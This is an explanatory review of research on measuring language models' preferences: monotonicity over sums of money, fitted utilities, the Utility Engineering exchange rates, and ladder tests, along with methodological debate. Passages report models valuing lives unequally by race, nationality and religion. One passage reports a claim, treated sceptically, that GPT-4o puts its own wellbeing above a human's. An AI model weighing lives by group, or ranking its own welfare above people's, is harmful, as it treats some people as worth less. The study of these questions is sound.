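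One critic of *Utility Engineering* has proposed a smaller version of this design as a pilot. The largest experiment of this type so far used investments instead of sums of money.

### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Tang and Kejriwal (2022), in *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, studied whether BERT, an early language model from Google, and three similar models could be trained to prefer a high-value item, such as a diamond, to a low-value one, such as a plastic pen. They had to settle this before testing the models on bets, because judging whether a bet is rational requires knowing what the bettor values.

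Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without modifying them. Seven were open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The five closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each question described two annual portfolios by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the actual return varies. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the model's next token was its choice.

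The portfolios had returns from 2% to 18% in one-point steps and standard deviations from 10% to 55% in five-point steps, which gives 170 combinations. In the monotonicity questions, the better portfolio had the higher return and the lower standard deviation, so a model could not answer correctly by always choosing the bigger numbers.

Buchanan and Foster read the open-weight models' logits and asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models each monotonicity question 20 times in each order. For Google's closed model, they used the probability of the first token, which took only one query per prompt. Their monotonicity index is the share of pairs on which a model was more likely to choose the better portfolio, after correcting for position. All twelve models scored 1.000. The seven open-weight models also scored 1.000 on two other wordings of the question.

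An index like this can hide weak preferences, but these were not weak. The researchers measured them in the open-weight models on another set of questions, and also counted how often a model stuck with the same position when the options swapped places:

| Type of pair | Average logit gap | Position decided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better in both respects | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return, but also higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
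| Equally good by the researchers' utility formula | 1.8 | 42% |

With a gap of 6.1, a model chooses the better portfolio about 99.8% of the time at temperature 1. The 0% is 0 of 1,260 comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.3%. These models showed position effects throughout, but the effects changed the choice only when the options were close in value.

Adding a third portfolio caused more trouble. Buchanan and Foster made it worse than both of the others, so it should not have affected how the model weighed the original two. They scored each comparison as

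$$I = \frac{2}{1+\exp(|D|)}$$

where *D* is the change in the log-odds between the original portfolios. A score of 1 means that the third option changed nothing. The averages ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15. A shift of that size could easily reverse a close choice. If the better portfolio started with a logit gap of 6.1, though, the model would still favor it by about 29 to 1.

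Letting four of the smaller open-weight models reason in writing did not remove the position effects either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of being listed first grew from 0.17 to 2.6 logits, and Qwen 3 8B went from favoring the first option to favoring the second.

When the portfolio with the higher return is also riskier, there is no correct answer, and the choice depends on the model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster estimated this attitude with the formula

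$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. To see what the difference means, compare a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10% with one that has an 8% return and a standard deviation of 25%. By this formula, a model takes the riskier one if its β is below 3/564, or about 0.0053. Qwen 3 14B, with a β of 0.003, should take it, and Ministral 3, with 0.011, should not.

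But Ministral's β fell to 0.004 under both of the other wordings, which would reverse its choice, while its monotonicity score stayed at 1.000. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that models rank a clearly better option above a worse one than that each model has a fixed risk preference. Developers can also change this preference through training. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward a β of 0.0045, its β on new questions was 0.00456 and its monotonicity score remained perfect.

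Portfolios differ from sums of money, and these had two figures that favored the same option. But Ajayi and colleagues found a similar result with other goods, where models were 97.3% accurate when choosing between two steps of the same ladder. It would be surprising if a model consistently chose $600,000 over $800,000 when asked directly.

### Two invented currencies

Models sometimes choose less when the prompt gives them a reason to. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that the currencies were objectively equal, with a one-to-one exchange rate, but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. In half of the 400 sessions, they switched the names so that people favored Tanas.

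The model then had to choose between a lottery and a safe payment. The lottery gave a 50% chance of 10 Tenits and a 50% chance of 10 Tanas, so either outcome was worth 10 units. The safe payment was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency, and taking 5 meant giving up half the value.

Yechiam and Tarabeih compared how often models took the safe payment in the favored currency and in the other one. This matters because a model that disliked lotteries in general, or misunderstood this one, might take the safe payment in either currency. When the payment was 10 units and the favoritism cost nothing, 37.5% of sessions followed the human preference. When the payment was 5 units, 17.0% did, for an average loss of 0.85 units out of 10 across all sessions.

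The 17.0% is hard to explain as a preference for Tenits. If a Tenit is worth 1 to the model and a Tana is worth *v*, the lottery is worth 5 + 5*v* on average. A model that doesn't mind risk should take 10 safe Tenits if *v* is below 1, and 8 if *v* is below 0.6. It should take 5 only if *v* is below zero, which would make Tanas worse than nothing. A model that dislikes risk might take the 5 Tenits at a slightly higher *v*, but it would still have to regard Tanas as nearly worthless, and nothing in the prompt suggests that people see them that way.

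Imitation is a better explanation. The researchers had just invented the currencies, so the models could hardly have had an existing preference among them, and their choices followed whichever currency the prompt said people favored. Yechiam and Tarabeih concede that copying people's preferences is not necessarily irrational by itself, since a currency's popularity could be a sign that people have some unstated reason for liking it more.

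To rule that out, they ran a second experiment in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who treats the currencies as equal would make the same choices, so these choices are not evidence that people favor Tenits. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before. In every session, GPT-4o treated the choices in its written answer as evidence that people liked one currency more. In another experiment, on attitudes to losses, the models copied the reported behavior of 43 people as readily as that of 10,583.

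The amounts still affected the models' choices, since the models followed the human preference less often when doing so cost more. But the experiment shows how a prompt can produce choices of less over more that repeated sampling would not remove. Those choices would probably disappear if the researcher deleted the sentences about other people. A test of a model's own ranking of sums should therefore leave out any report of what people chose.

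### Misread numbers

A model may also pick the smaller sum because it misjudges which number is larger. How likely this is depends heavily on the notation. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, such as 570 and 580. When the question mixed notations, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, and seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

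GPT-4.1 made errors however far apart the two numbers were, but especially when they were close. Two of the small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, almost always answered with the second number, which is a position effect rather than a misjudgment of size. Yuchi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the small models' internal activations, and it identified the larger number in about 94% to 99% of pairs. The models' answers often didn't reflect this information, so a model can give a wrong answer about two sums even when it has computed which is larger.

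Units of measurement cause more regular errors. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open-weight models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the quantities were far apart, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the quantities got closer.

The researchers then examined what predicted one model's answers, those of Qwen3-4B-Base, when two metric lengths differed by less than a factor of about 1.6. The actual difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly the model favored one answer. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Altering the parts of the models' internal activations that track these cues shifted the answers accordingly.

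Sasaki and colleagues did not test money, but "$950 thousand" and "$1.2 million" pose the same problem, because the smaller sum has the larger number in front of its unit. If a model gave too much weight to that number, it would consistently pick the smaller sum, whichever option came first, and drawing more samples would give the same result.

Decimals can also lead models to misjudge which amount is larger. Some models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such errors, links this to tokens. Models often receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so they may compare 11 with 9. The same error may occur with "$1.12 million" and "$1.5 million". Researchers can avoid both decimals and mixed units by writing every sum in whole dollars with the same punctuation.

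Consistent notation makes misreading less likely, and a control question can show whether it still happens. For each pair, the researcher also asks which sum is larger, with the same numbers, labels and orders. Adding a question about debts separates several explanations that would otherwise look alike:

| Which is larger? | Which would you rather receive? | Which would you rather owe? | Likely explanation |
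|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 | The model prefers more money |
| $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | It picks the bigger number whatever the question |
| $600,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | It misreads which number is bigger |
| $800,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | It treats both sums as debts |
| $800,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | It prefers less money |

Only the last row would be evidence against monotonicity. The researcher should ask the questions in separate conversations, because a model that has just called $800,000 the larger sum may repeat that answer when asked for its preference.

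The control also needs as many answers as the main question, because a model may misread the sums only some of the time. Suppose a model picks the smaller sum in 30% of trials and also names it as the larger one in 30% of trials. Misreading could then explain all of its apparent mistakes. If it picks the smaller sum in 60% of trials but names the wrong sum as larger in only 2%, misreading the numbers is unlikely to explain its choices. It may still have misread the rest of the question, for example by taking "receive" to mean receiving a bill, and the answers about debts would help to reveal that.

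## Ranking amounts by utilities fitted to choices

Models seldom pick the worse of two options when researchers ask them directly. But many claims about what models value rest on utilities fitted to their choices, and a fit can rank two amounts in the wrong order even if the model never chose the smaller over the larger. This happened when a reader reran the code behind *Utility Engineering*, the February 2025 study that started the debate over whether language models have values of their own.

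### How the study ranked 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues put forced choices among 500 outcomes to 23 models, 18 of them open-weight and five closed. They asked about only some of the 124,750 pairs, and let each round of answers determine the next questions:

1. Compare every outcome with the same small number of randomly chosen others, in both orders, and fit Thurstone's model to the answers.
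2. Among the pairs not yet asked about, find those whose fitted utilities are close and whose members have appeared in few comparisons.
3. Ask about a random batch of those pairs, and add other pairs at random if there are too few.
4. Fit the model again and return to step 2.

Mantas Mazeika, the study's lead author, later gave the budget as 2*n* log *n* pairs for *n* outcomes. With natural logarithms and 500 outcomes, that is about 6,200 pairs, or 5% of the total, and each outcome appears in about 25 of them. If the selection were purely random, a model would compare only about seven of the 136 possible pairs of dollar amounts. The order of most dollar amounts therefore depends on how each one compared with other kinds of outcomes, such as kayaks, elections and scientific discoveries.

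Concentrating on close pairs is efficient, because a question with a predictable answer adds little information. But if the early answers wrongly place two outcomes far apart, the procedure will probably never ask the model to compare them. An optional last step can reinforce this mistake by adding the fit's confident predictions to the data as if they were the model's answers.

Other researchers still use this approach. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) collected 12,500 adaptive comparisons among 500 items, about a tenth of the possible pairs, and assumed the same amount of noise in every item.

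Mazeika and colleagues tested their fitted utilities on held-out choices and found that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also expressed more decided preferences, and in the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Later tests with ladders have challenged this trend.

But accuracy across the whole list is a poor test of how well a fit orders amounts. If a fit ranks $600,000 immediately above $800,000, that mistake affects only one of 124,750 pairs.

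### From utilities to exchange rates

The most widely quoted results came from the logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues drew through the fitted utilities. Each good *X* has its own curve:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

An exchange rate then follows from finding two amounts with the same utility. The number of units of *X* that match *M* units of *Y* is

$$N = \exp\left(\frac{a_Y \ln M + b_Y - b_X}{a_X}\right)$$

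Suppose the curve for lives saved in one country is 0.5 ln *N* + 0.2, and the curve for a second country is 0.5 ln *N* + 1.0. One life in the second country has a utility of 1.0. The first country's curve reaches 1.0 when 0.5 ln *N* equals 0.8, so *N* is about 5. The model would count as willing to trade five lives in the first country for one in the second.

Because the two slopes are equal, the rate is five to one for any number of lives. If the first country's slope were 0.4, one life in the second country would match 7.4 in the first, but 100 lives in the second would match about 2,340 in the first, or 23 for each life. A single rate is meaningful only if the slopes are similar or the researcher states the amounts.

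Mazeika and colleagues found that, for GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. They excluded any good whose curve fitted badly, with a mean squared error above 0.05. An included curve could still miss the individual utilities by about 0.2 on average.

The formula turns modest differences in utility into large ratios, especially when the curves are flat. A rate of ten to one requires a gap of 1.15 between the curves when the slope is 0.5, but only 0.46 when the slope is 0.2. Without the slope, a rate of ten to one does not show how strong the underlying preference is, even though it may sound like contempt for American lives.

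### A rerun that put $600,000 above $800,000

The LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist, who found that GPT-4o mini's odds of choosing $30 over a life varied between requests, reran some of the exchange-rate experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000.

Nostalgebraist thought this result more likely came from the estimation than from a preference for less money. In the commenter's experience, the models got such pairs right whenever someone asked about them directly. The estimation had to infer the order of the two sums from comparisons of each sum with other things.

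Sampling noise was probably not the main cause, because nostalgebraist had changed the code to read the probabilities of the answers instead of counting five sampled answers. The remaining possible causes are the selection of comparisons and the quirks of particular questions. For example, a model might favor money over a horse slightly less in the one question that mentions $800,000.

The choice of comparisons may have mattered a great deal. The experiments were about saving people from terminal illness, and the dollar amounts were included only as a unit of measurement. According to Mazeika, the models ranked nearly all of these amounts at the bottom. If two sums both lose to every life saved, those comparisons give little evidence of which sum the model prefers. In Thurstone's model, if every option's noise has a standard deviation of 1, comparing a sum with an outcome four units higher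 gives about 1/28 as much information about the sum's utility as comparing it with an outcome of equal utility.

Mazeika replied that swaps between nearby numbers are normal with noisy data, and that the amounts were approximately in order. When the team compared every pair, the dollar amounts were often all in the right order. The team asked about fewer pairs as a compromise between accuracy and cost. As Mazeika remembered it, the utilities from fewer pairs correlated at between 0.90 and 0.97 with those from comparing every pair.

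The two also disagreed about whether running the procedure for longer would help, but they meant different things by it. Nostalgebraist meant gathering more comparisons. Mazeika was talking about running the fit for longer on the comparisons already gathered, and said this wouldn't help because the fit converges within a few thousand steps. They agree on the substance, since gathering more comparisons can go no further than comparing every pair.

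Nostalgebraist also gave a hypothetical example, a fit that ranks $10 above $10,000, to show how one error could affect others. Everything the model had compared with $10 but not with $10,000 would be ranked too high. Nostalgebraist had seen misordered pairs in the reruns, but the only amounts reported from an actual fit were $600,000 and $800,000.

### How often noise would swap two sums

The two pairs would have very different implications. Mazeika's correlations give a rough idea of the errors. If the utilities from comparing every pair have a standard deviation of 1, and using fewer pairs adds an independent error to each, a correlation of 0.97 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.25, and a correlation of 0.90 to about 0.48.

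Now suppose that the utility of money is 0.2 ln *N*, plus a constant that cancels out. The true gap between $600,000 and $800,000 is 0.2 × ln(4/3), or 0.058. With an error of 0.25 on each utility, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.25 × √2, or 0.354. The chance that the fit swaps the two sums is

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.058}{0.354}\right) \approx 0.435$$

The same calculation for other pairs gives these results:

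| Pair | True gap | Swapped if the error is 0.25 | Swapped if the error is 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 and $800,000 | 0.06 | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| $100,000 and $300,000 | 0.22 | 26.7% | 37.4% |
| $10 and $10,000 | 1.38 | 0.005% | 2.2% |

With errors of this size, the fit is little better than chance at ordering $600,000 and $800,000, so the order it gives is almost no evidence of whether the model prefers more money or less. To bring the risk of a swap below 5%, the error would have to fall to about 0.025. If errors shrink with more data as sampling noise does, that would take about 100 times as many comparisons, while asking directly about the two sums would take far fewer.

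If the error is 0.25, noise would cause a fit to rank $10 above $10,000 only about once in 20,000 fits, so that ranking would deserve an investigation. The model might have misread one of the numbers, the fitting code might have a bug, or the model might really prefer the smaller sum. If the error is 0.48, noise is a more realistic explanation. With that error, a list of 17 sums, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from $1 to $100 million, would contain about 0.4 swaps on average between amounts that differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

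Researchers can estimate these risks from their own data. To compare models, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* resamples its items 1,000 times and refits the utilities each time. Resampling the comparisons in the same way would show how many of the fits give $600,000 the higher utility.

Even a large error in the fitted utility of one sum of money would have a limited effect on the utilities of other outcomes. If the fit overestimated the utility of $10 by 1.4 units, then for an outcome with 25 comparisons, one of them against the $10, it would overestimate the utility by roughly 1.4/25, or 0.06.

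Nostalgebraist guessed that the errors would mostly cancel out in the exchange rates, and the arithmetic supports this. If each curve is fitted to ten amounts with independent errors of 0.25, its height in the middle of the range is off by about 0.08, and the gap between two such curves is off by about 0.11. This typically changes the exchange rate by a factor of 1.25 if the slope is 0.5, or 1.75 if it is 0.2. Neither factor is nearly large enough to produce a ten-to-one rate between things the model values equally. Mazeika also reported nearly identical rates across repeated runs. The swapped sums are therefore a reason to distrust the order of nearby amounts, but only a weak reason to distrust the large exchange rates.

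### Whether more comparisons restore the order

If the swaps come from sparse data, they should become rarer as researchers ask about more pairs. Zhou and Ackerman provide the best evidence that this happens. Before testing whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work, they fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Three of their lists contained numbers of people or animals saved, grouped by religion, species or country.

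They also selected pairs adaptively, but from much shorter lists of 150 to 168 outcomes. The median fit used about 9,100 answers, or about 4,550 pairs asked in both orders. That is between a third and a half of all the pairs in a list, compared with 5% in the original study.

For each group, Zhou and Ackerman calculated the rank correlation between the number saved and its fitted utility. A correlation of 1 means that every larger number ranked higher. The average was 0.9998, and the lowest value for any model on any list was 0.9979. For animals and countries, the correlation was 1.0000 in every model. The religions averaged 0.9994, which is consistent with a few swaps, since swapping one pair of neighbors in a list of 30 amounts lowers the correlation only to 0.9996. These models were newer and ran at temperature zero, so the extra comparisons may not be the only reason for the improvement.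 But we would expect this result if the models valued more lives above fewer and the earlier swaps came from the estimation.

The results for money are less clear. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes, with 20 answers per pair in each of five settings. In one setting, the models got only the question. In the others, they answered while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

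Eleven of the outcomes range from owing $100 million, through no change, to receiving $100 million. If the fitted utilities had increased from the largest debt to the largest gain in every setting, these eleven would always have ranked in the same order, and the rank correlation between any two settings would have been 1. The correlation was at least 0.99 for every pair of settings with Llama 3.3 70B, but as low as 0.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

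Misordering owing $1, no change and receiving $1 would matter little, since they are practically equivalent, and completely reversing them would lower the correlation only to 0.96. Reversing the order of all five debts would lower it only to 0.82, so a correlation of 0.60 requires bigger changes. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain it, because each outcome appeared in 980 answers per setting.

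*LLMs Contain Multitudes* traces the low figure to the Reddit setting, which gave debts more weight. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing, and Claude may have picked the outcome that would make a better post, since people do write about their debts on Reddit. A lasting reversal has to survive rewording, so a ranking that changes with the kind of text the model is writing doesn't count as one. The same model ranked every clearly better portfolio above the worse one when Buchanan and Foster asked without any such setting. Still, the result shows that comparing every pair doesn't guarantee the right order if the question leads the model to consider something else.

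### Building monotonicity into the fit

Nostalgebraist suggested avoiding the problem by building the assumption that more is better into the fit. A researcher would first, in a pilot test, ask the model directly to choose between some pairs of amounts. If the model always chose the larger amount, the researcher could fill in the answers for all such pairs without asking. If it sometimes chose the smaller one, that would be an interesting result in itself, and it could not be an artifact of inference from indirect comparisons.

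The fit could instead assume the logarithmic curve from the start. For 17 sums of money, this would replace 17 separately fitted means with two numbers, *a* and *b*. Each comparison involving any of the sums would then help estimate the utilities of all the others.

Mazeika fitted the utilities without restricting their shape, then examined the shape. The utilities often follow a logarithmic curve, and this is a finding because the method did not assume one.

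Filling in answers also conflicts with how Thurstone's model treats noise. With a gap of 0.058 and a standard deviation of 1 for each sum, Thurstone's model predicts that $800,000 beats $600,000 in only about 52% of direct choices. Language models choose a plainly superior option much more often than that. To reproduce the 99.8% win rate that Buchanan and Foster's logits implied for the better portfolio, the fit would have to put the two sums about 4.1 units apart. On the curve 0.2 ln *N*, $1 and $100 million are only 3.7 units apart.

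The conflict arises because Thurstone's model gives each option its own independent noise. A language model choosing between two sums can compare them directly, and whatever makes its valuation of money vary should affect both sums alike. Filled-in answers would put the sums in the right order, but they would also stretch the distances between their utilities, and exchange rates depend on those distances. Comparing every pair also stretches these distances, because it includes direct choices between sums.

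Requiring only that utility never fall as the sum rises would avoid most of this stretching. If the unrestricted estimates were 1.10 for $600,000 and 1.00 for $800,000, and equally precise, the restricted fit would give both sums 1.05. This tie would be a fair description of the evidence, since the fit cannot determine their order.

Any of these restrictions would hide a real preference for less money. If a model misread "$1.2 million" as smaller than "$950 thousand", the restricted utilities would still be in order. The restrictions also remove the swaps, whose number can reveal a problem with the fit. With an error of 0.25, a list of 17 evenly spaced sums should contain about four swaps between neighbors, so a fit with ten has a problem that the error estimate missed. It makes sense to run the unrestricted fit first and publish its swaps, then ask the model directly about the swapped pairs,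 and impose monotonicity only if it gets them right.

### Options read as news

A more basic objection to the exchange rates comes from nostalgebraist, who argued that models may treat the question in *Utility Engineering* as a choice between two pieces of news, because it presents the options as observations about the world.

The commenter reached this idea by asking GPT-4o mini why it had picked $30 over saving a person from a terminal illness. The model answered that the money would be a tangible benefit, and that the other option gave too little context about the rescue's wider effects. Nothing in the explanation suggested that the patient would die if the model took the $30. The choice is easier to defend if the options are read as news, because people survive serious illnesses every day and strangers rarely hand out money.

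Nostalgebraist illustrated the problem with two reports, one that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria and one that someone in the United States has. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the first report is mostly good news about a recovery. The disease is rare in the United States, so the second report also suggests something unusual, perhaps an outbreak. Someone who valued both lives equally could reasonably prefer the first report, so a study that recorded this preference as a higher value for Nigerian lives would misdescribe it.

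Mazeika answered that the team had meant the models to judge each report against what they already expected. The questions were about terminal illness, which exists everywhere, so learning that a thousand people in some country are terminally ill should not change anyone's picture of that country. To test whether the models were reacting to differences in health care, the team had also tried describing the patients as people "who would otherwise die", and got similar results. Nostalgebraist replied that malaria was a deliberately extreme example of a problem that also affects the actual questions.

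Nostalgebraist rewrote the options so that each one also described what happened to the other party. In the choice about $30, the model received nothing and the patient lived in one option, and the model received $30 and the patient died in the other. GPT-4o mini chose to save the patient more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first. When nostalgebraist repeated the full experiments with options written this way, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, though the rates still weren't exactly one to one.

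Mazeika's point about terminal illness doesn't explain why the gaps shrank. But the experiment doesn't prove that the models had been reading the options as news, because the new wording also mentioned the deaths of particular groups, and a model trained to treat people equally might respond to that. Either way, the size of the original rates depended on a choice between wordings that the two sides regarded as equivalent or nearly so.

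The objection has little force for sums of money, because news of receiving $800,000 implies nothing bad that news of receiving $600,000 wouldn't. For lives saved, Zhou and Ackerman found a nearly perfect ordering, which suggests that any bad news implied by a larger number rarely outweighs the good.

### Exchange rates in newer models and other wordings

In October 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and still found large exchange rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person about an eighth as much as saving a Black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally, but valued white people about a twentieth as much as the others. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across both race and sex.

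Claude Haiku 4.5's ranking of immigrants seems to have followed the connotations of the labels, which casts doubt on what the rates measure. Arctotherium's categories included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two labels for largely the same people. The model put the first label at the top of the list and the second next to the bottom. A model with a settled view of how much these people's lives are worth should have given the two labels similar values.

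Agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, were at the bottom of the same list. By Arctotherium's calculation, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one undocumented immigrant as much as about 7,000 ICE agents. Part of that rate comes from the shape of the curve. The logarithm of 7,000 is about 8.9, so the rate corresponds to a gap of 1.8 units of utility if the slope is 0.2, and 4.4 units if the slope is 0.5. Both are substantial preferences, but the first is less than half the size of the second, and we can't tell from the rate alone which one the model has.

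The word "you" causes similar trouble. In a small experiment with GPT-4o mini, nostalgebraist offered extra years of healthy life to different recipients. The model valued the years most when they went to "you", less when they went to "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant, and least when they went to an AI assistant with no mention of "you". The claim that GPT-4o puts its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American depends on the model understanding that "you" refers to an AI. GPT-4o mini, at least, does not seem to assume this.

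Letting a model decline to choose changes the results even more. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the eleven countries from the original exchange-rate analysis, in both directions. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model answered "No preference" for 100% of the pairs. Without the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries reappeared.

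Khan and colleagues see the hierarchy as a product of the forced choice. But a model may instead have learned that "no preference" is the proper answer to questions about the worth of human lives, whatever it would do under pressure. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such preferences if asked outright. The two studies also measured different things, since the newer one averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. Choices between unequal numbers of lives would be a better test. If GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, it should prefer saving one person in Japan to saving five in the United States, even when it can answer that it has no preference.

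Reasoning before answering seems to bring the rates down. Mazeika said on LessWrong that it moved them much closer to one to one, and compared answers given without reasoning to a person's snap judgments. This matters in practice because a model will often reason before making an important decision. But the models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* all reasoned first, and their rates still changed with the kind of text they were writing.

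The broad order of the 50 outcomes in that study was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. The exchange rate between two outcomes was the ratio of their utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios, one per setting, was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of that spread would appear even if the setting had no effect, because noise alone makes the estimates differ. The ratios also become erratic when the denominator is close to zero.

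For a human life against $1 million or $100 million, the median figure was about 1.89. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* interprets this as the monetary value of a life nearly doubling from one setting to another, which would be right if utility rose in proportion to money. If utility is instead logarithmic in money, the change in dollars is far greater. For example, if $*N* has a utility of 0.2 ln *N*, a life with a utility of 2 is worth about $22,000, and one with a utility of 3 about $3.3 million.

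## Comparing rising amounts with a fixed alternative

A fitted utility is estimated from answers about many outcomes, so when it puts two amounts in the wrong order, it is hard to tell which answers caused the mistake. A ladder makes the source easier to find. The researcher takes a series of options that get steadily better, asks the model to choose between each one and the same unrelated option, and checks whether the win rate ever falls as the options improve. If a model chooses $600,000 over a furnished apartment in 14 of 20 trials, it should choose $800,000 over the apartment at least as often, apart from noise.

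Ajayi and colleagues ran this test on 16 model configurations, with about 420,000 questions for each. Only about 60% of the win-rate curves rose without a dip, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had overstated how coherent models' values are. The share of the other 40% that noise can explain depends on how they built the ladders and what they counted as a dip.

### Building the ladders

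The ladders come from the 510 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues wrote. Ajayi and colleagues removed the unsuitable ones, including the dollar amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for a property in each remaining outcome that could be stronger or weaker, and wrote three worse and three better versions. It was told to vary quality or magnitude rather than number, so it could change a generator from poor to excellent but not change one generator into five.

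One seven-step ladder is built around the outcome "A human is happy for ten minutes", which is the fourth step. In the slides by Ajayi and colleagues, the three steps below it are a faint flicker of contentment, a slight pleasantness, and a mild, low-key happiness. The three above it are a notably strong happiness, a happiness equal to the best moments of the person's life, and one more intense than anything the person has felt before.

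This process produced 146 ladders, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 audited them in three ways:

- It chose between every two steps of a ladder, in both orders. The ladder stayed if at least 95% of the 42 answers matched the intended order, and 123 did.
- It put all seven steps in order at once, without knowing their numbers. It recovered the exact order for 109 ladders.
- It judged each pair of neighboring steps ten times, deciding whether the higher step was a clean improvement or brought in some other change. This check removed 22 ladders and left 124.

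100 ladders passed all three checks, but the last check was lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders had six clean steps, and another 115 were inconclusive and stayed in. The researchers dropped a ladder only if at least four of its six steps were seriously suspect. Under their statistical threshold, a step counted as seriously suspect only when all ten verdicts went against it. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore contain a step that GPT-5.5 did not consistently regard as a clean improvement. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighboring steps apart.

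The wording also changes with the property. The fourth step is always the original outcome. Opus wrote the other six, often at greater length. In the happiness ladder, the fourth step has 7 words and the third has 22. If a model favors detailed descriptions, the win rate could dip at the fourth step even if the model always prefers more happiness.

### Dips in the win rate

Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question ten times in each order at temperature zero. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 curves. Their main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall. It averaged 59.5% across models, ranging from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

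One fixed alternative was saving an alligator from death. When GLM-4.5-Hybrid, the version trained as an assistant, had to choose between this and each step of the happiness ladder, the win rate for happiness fell from the third step to the fourth and again from the sixth to the seventh.

The same models were 97.3% accurate when they chose directly between two steps of a ladder. Ajayi and colleagues argue that the dips therefore contradict the models' own rankings, not just the researchers' view of what is better. This is a good reason to take the dips seriously. But comparing 97.3% with 59.5% exaggerates the contradiction, because the first figure is the share of single answers that were correct and the second is the share of whole curves that passed. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 97.3% chance of being in order, only about 85% of the curves would pass.

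The scores also varied by topic. Without reasoning, models averaged 68% on ladders about life and species, 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. The low figures are based on very few ladders, one about religion and three about personal freedom, compared with 29 about US politics.

### How often an orderly preference would fail

The strict test is hard to pass even for a model whose preferences are perfectly ordered. Suppose the true choice probabilities rise in equal steps from 0.2 to 0.8, and the researcher collects 20 independent answers at each step. Let *X*ᵢ be the number of times the model picks the ladder option at step *i*. The curve passes if no count is lower than the one before it, and the chance of that is at most

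$$P(\text{pass}) \leq \prod_{i=1}^{6} P(X_i \leq X_{i+1}), \qquad X_i \sim \text{Binomial}(20,p_i)$$

The six probabilities are about 82%, 80%, 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%, and their product is about 27%. The true chance of passing the test is lower because neighboring comparisons share a step. For instance, an unusually high count at the fourth step makes that step look better than the third but also makes the fifth look worse than the fourth. An exact calculation gives about 19%, so this model would fail the test about four times out of five even though it never prefers less.

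Steeper curves pass more often, and one that rises from 0.05 to 0.95 passes up to 56% of the time. More answers per step also raise the pass rate. With 200, the original curve would pass more than 90% of the time.

At the other extreme, a curve that stays at 0 or 1 passes the strict test automatically. If a model would always rather save the alligator, however happy the human, the human's win rate is zero at every step. This is coherent, but it is little evidence of whether the model prefers more happiness to less. The strict test therefore favors models whose choices depend mostly on the alternative and hardly at all on the ladder.

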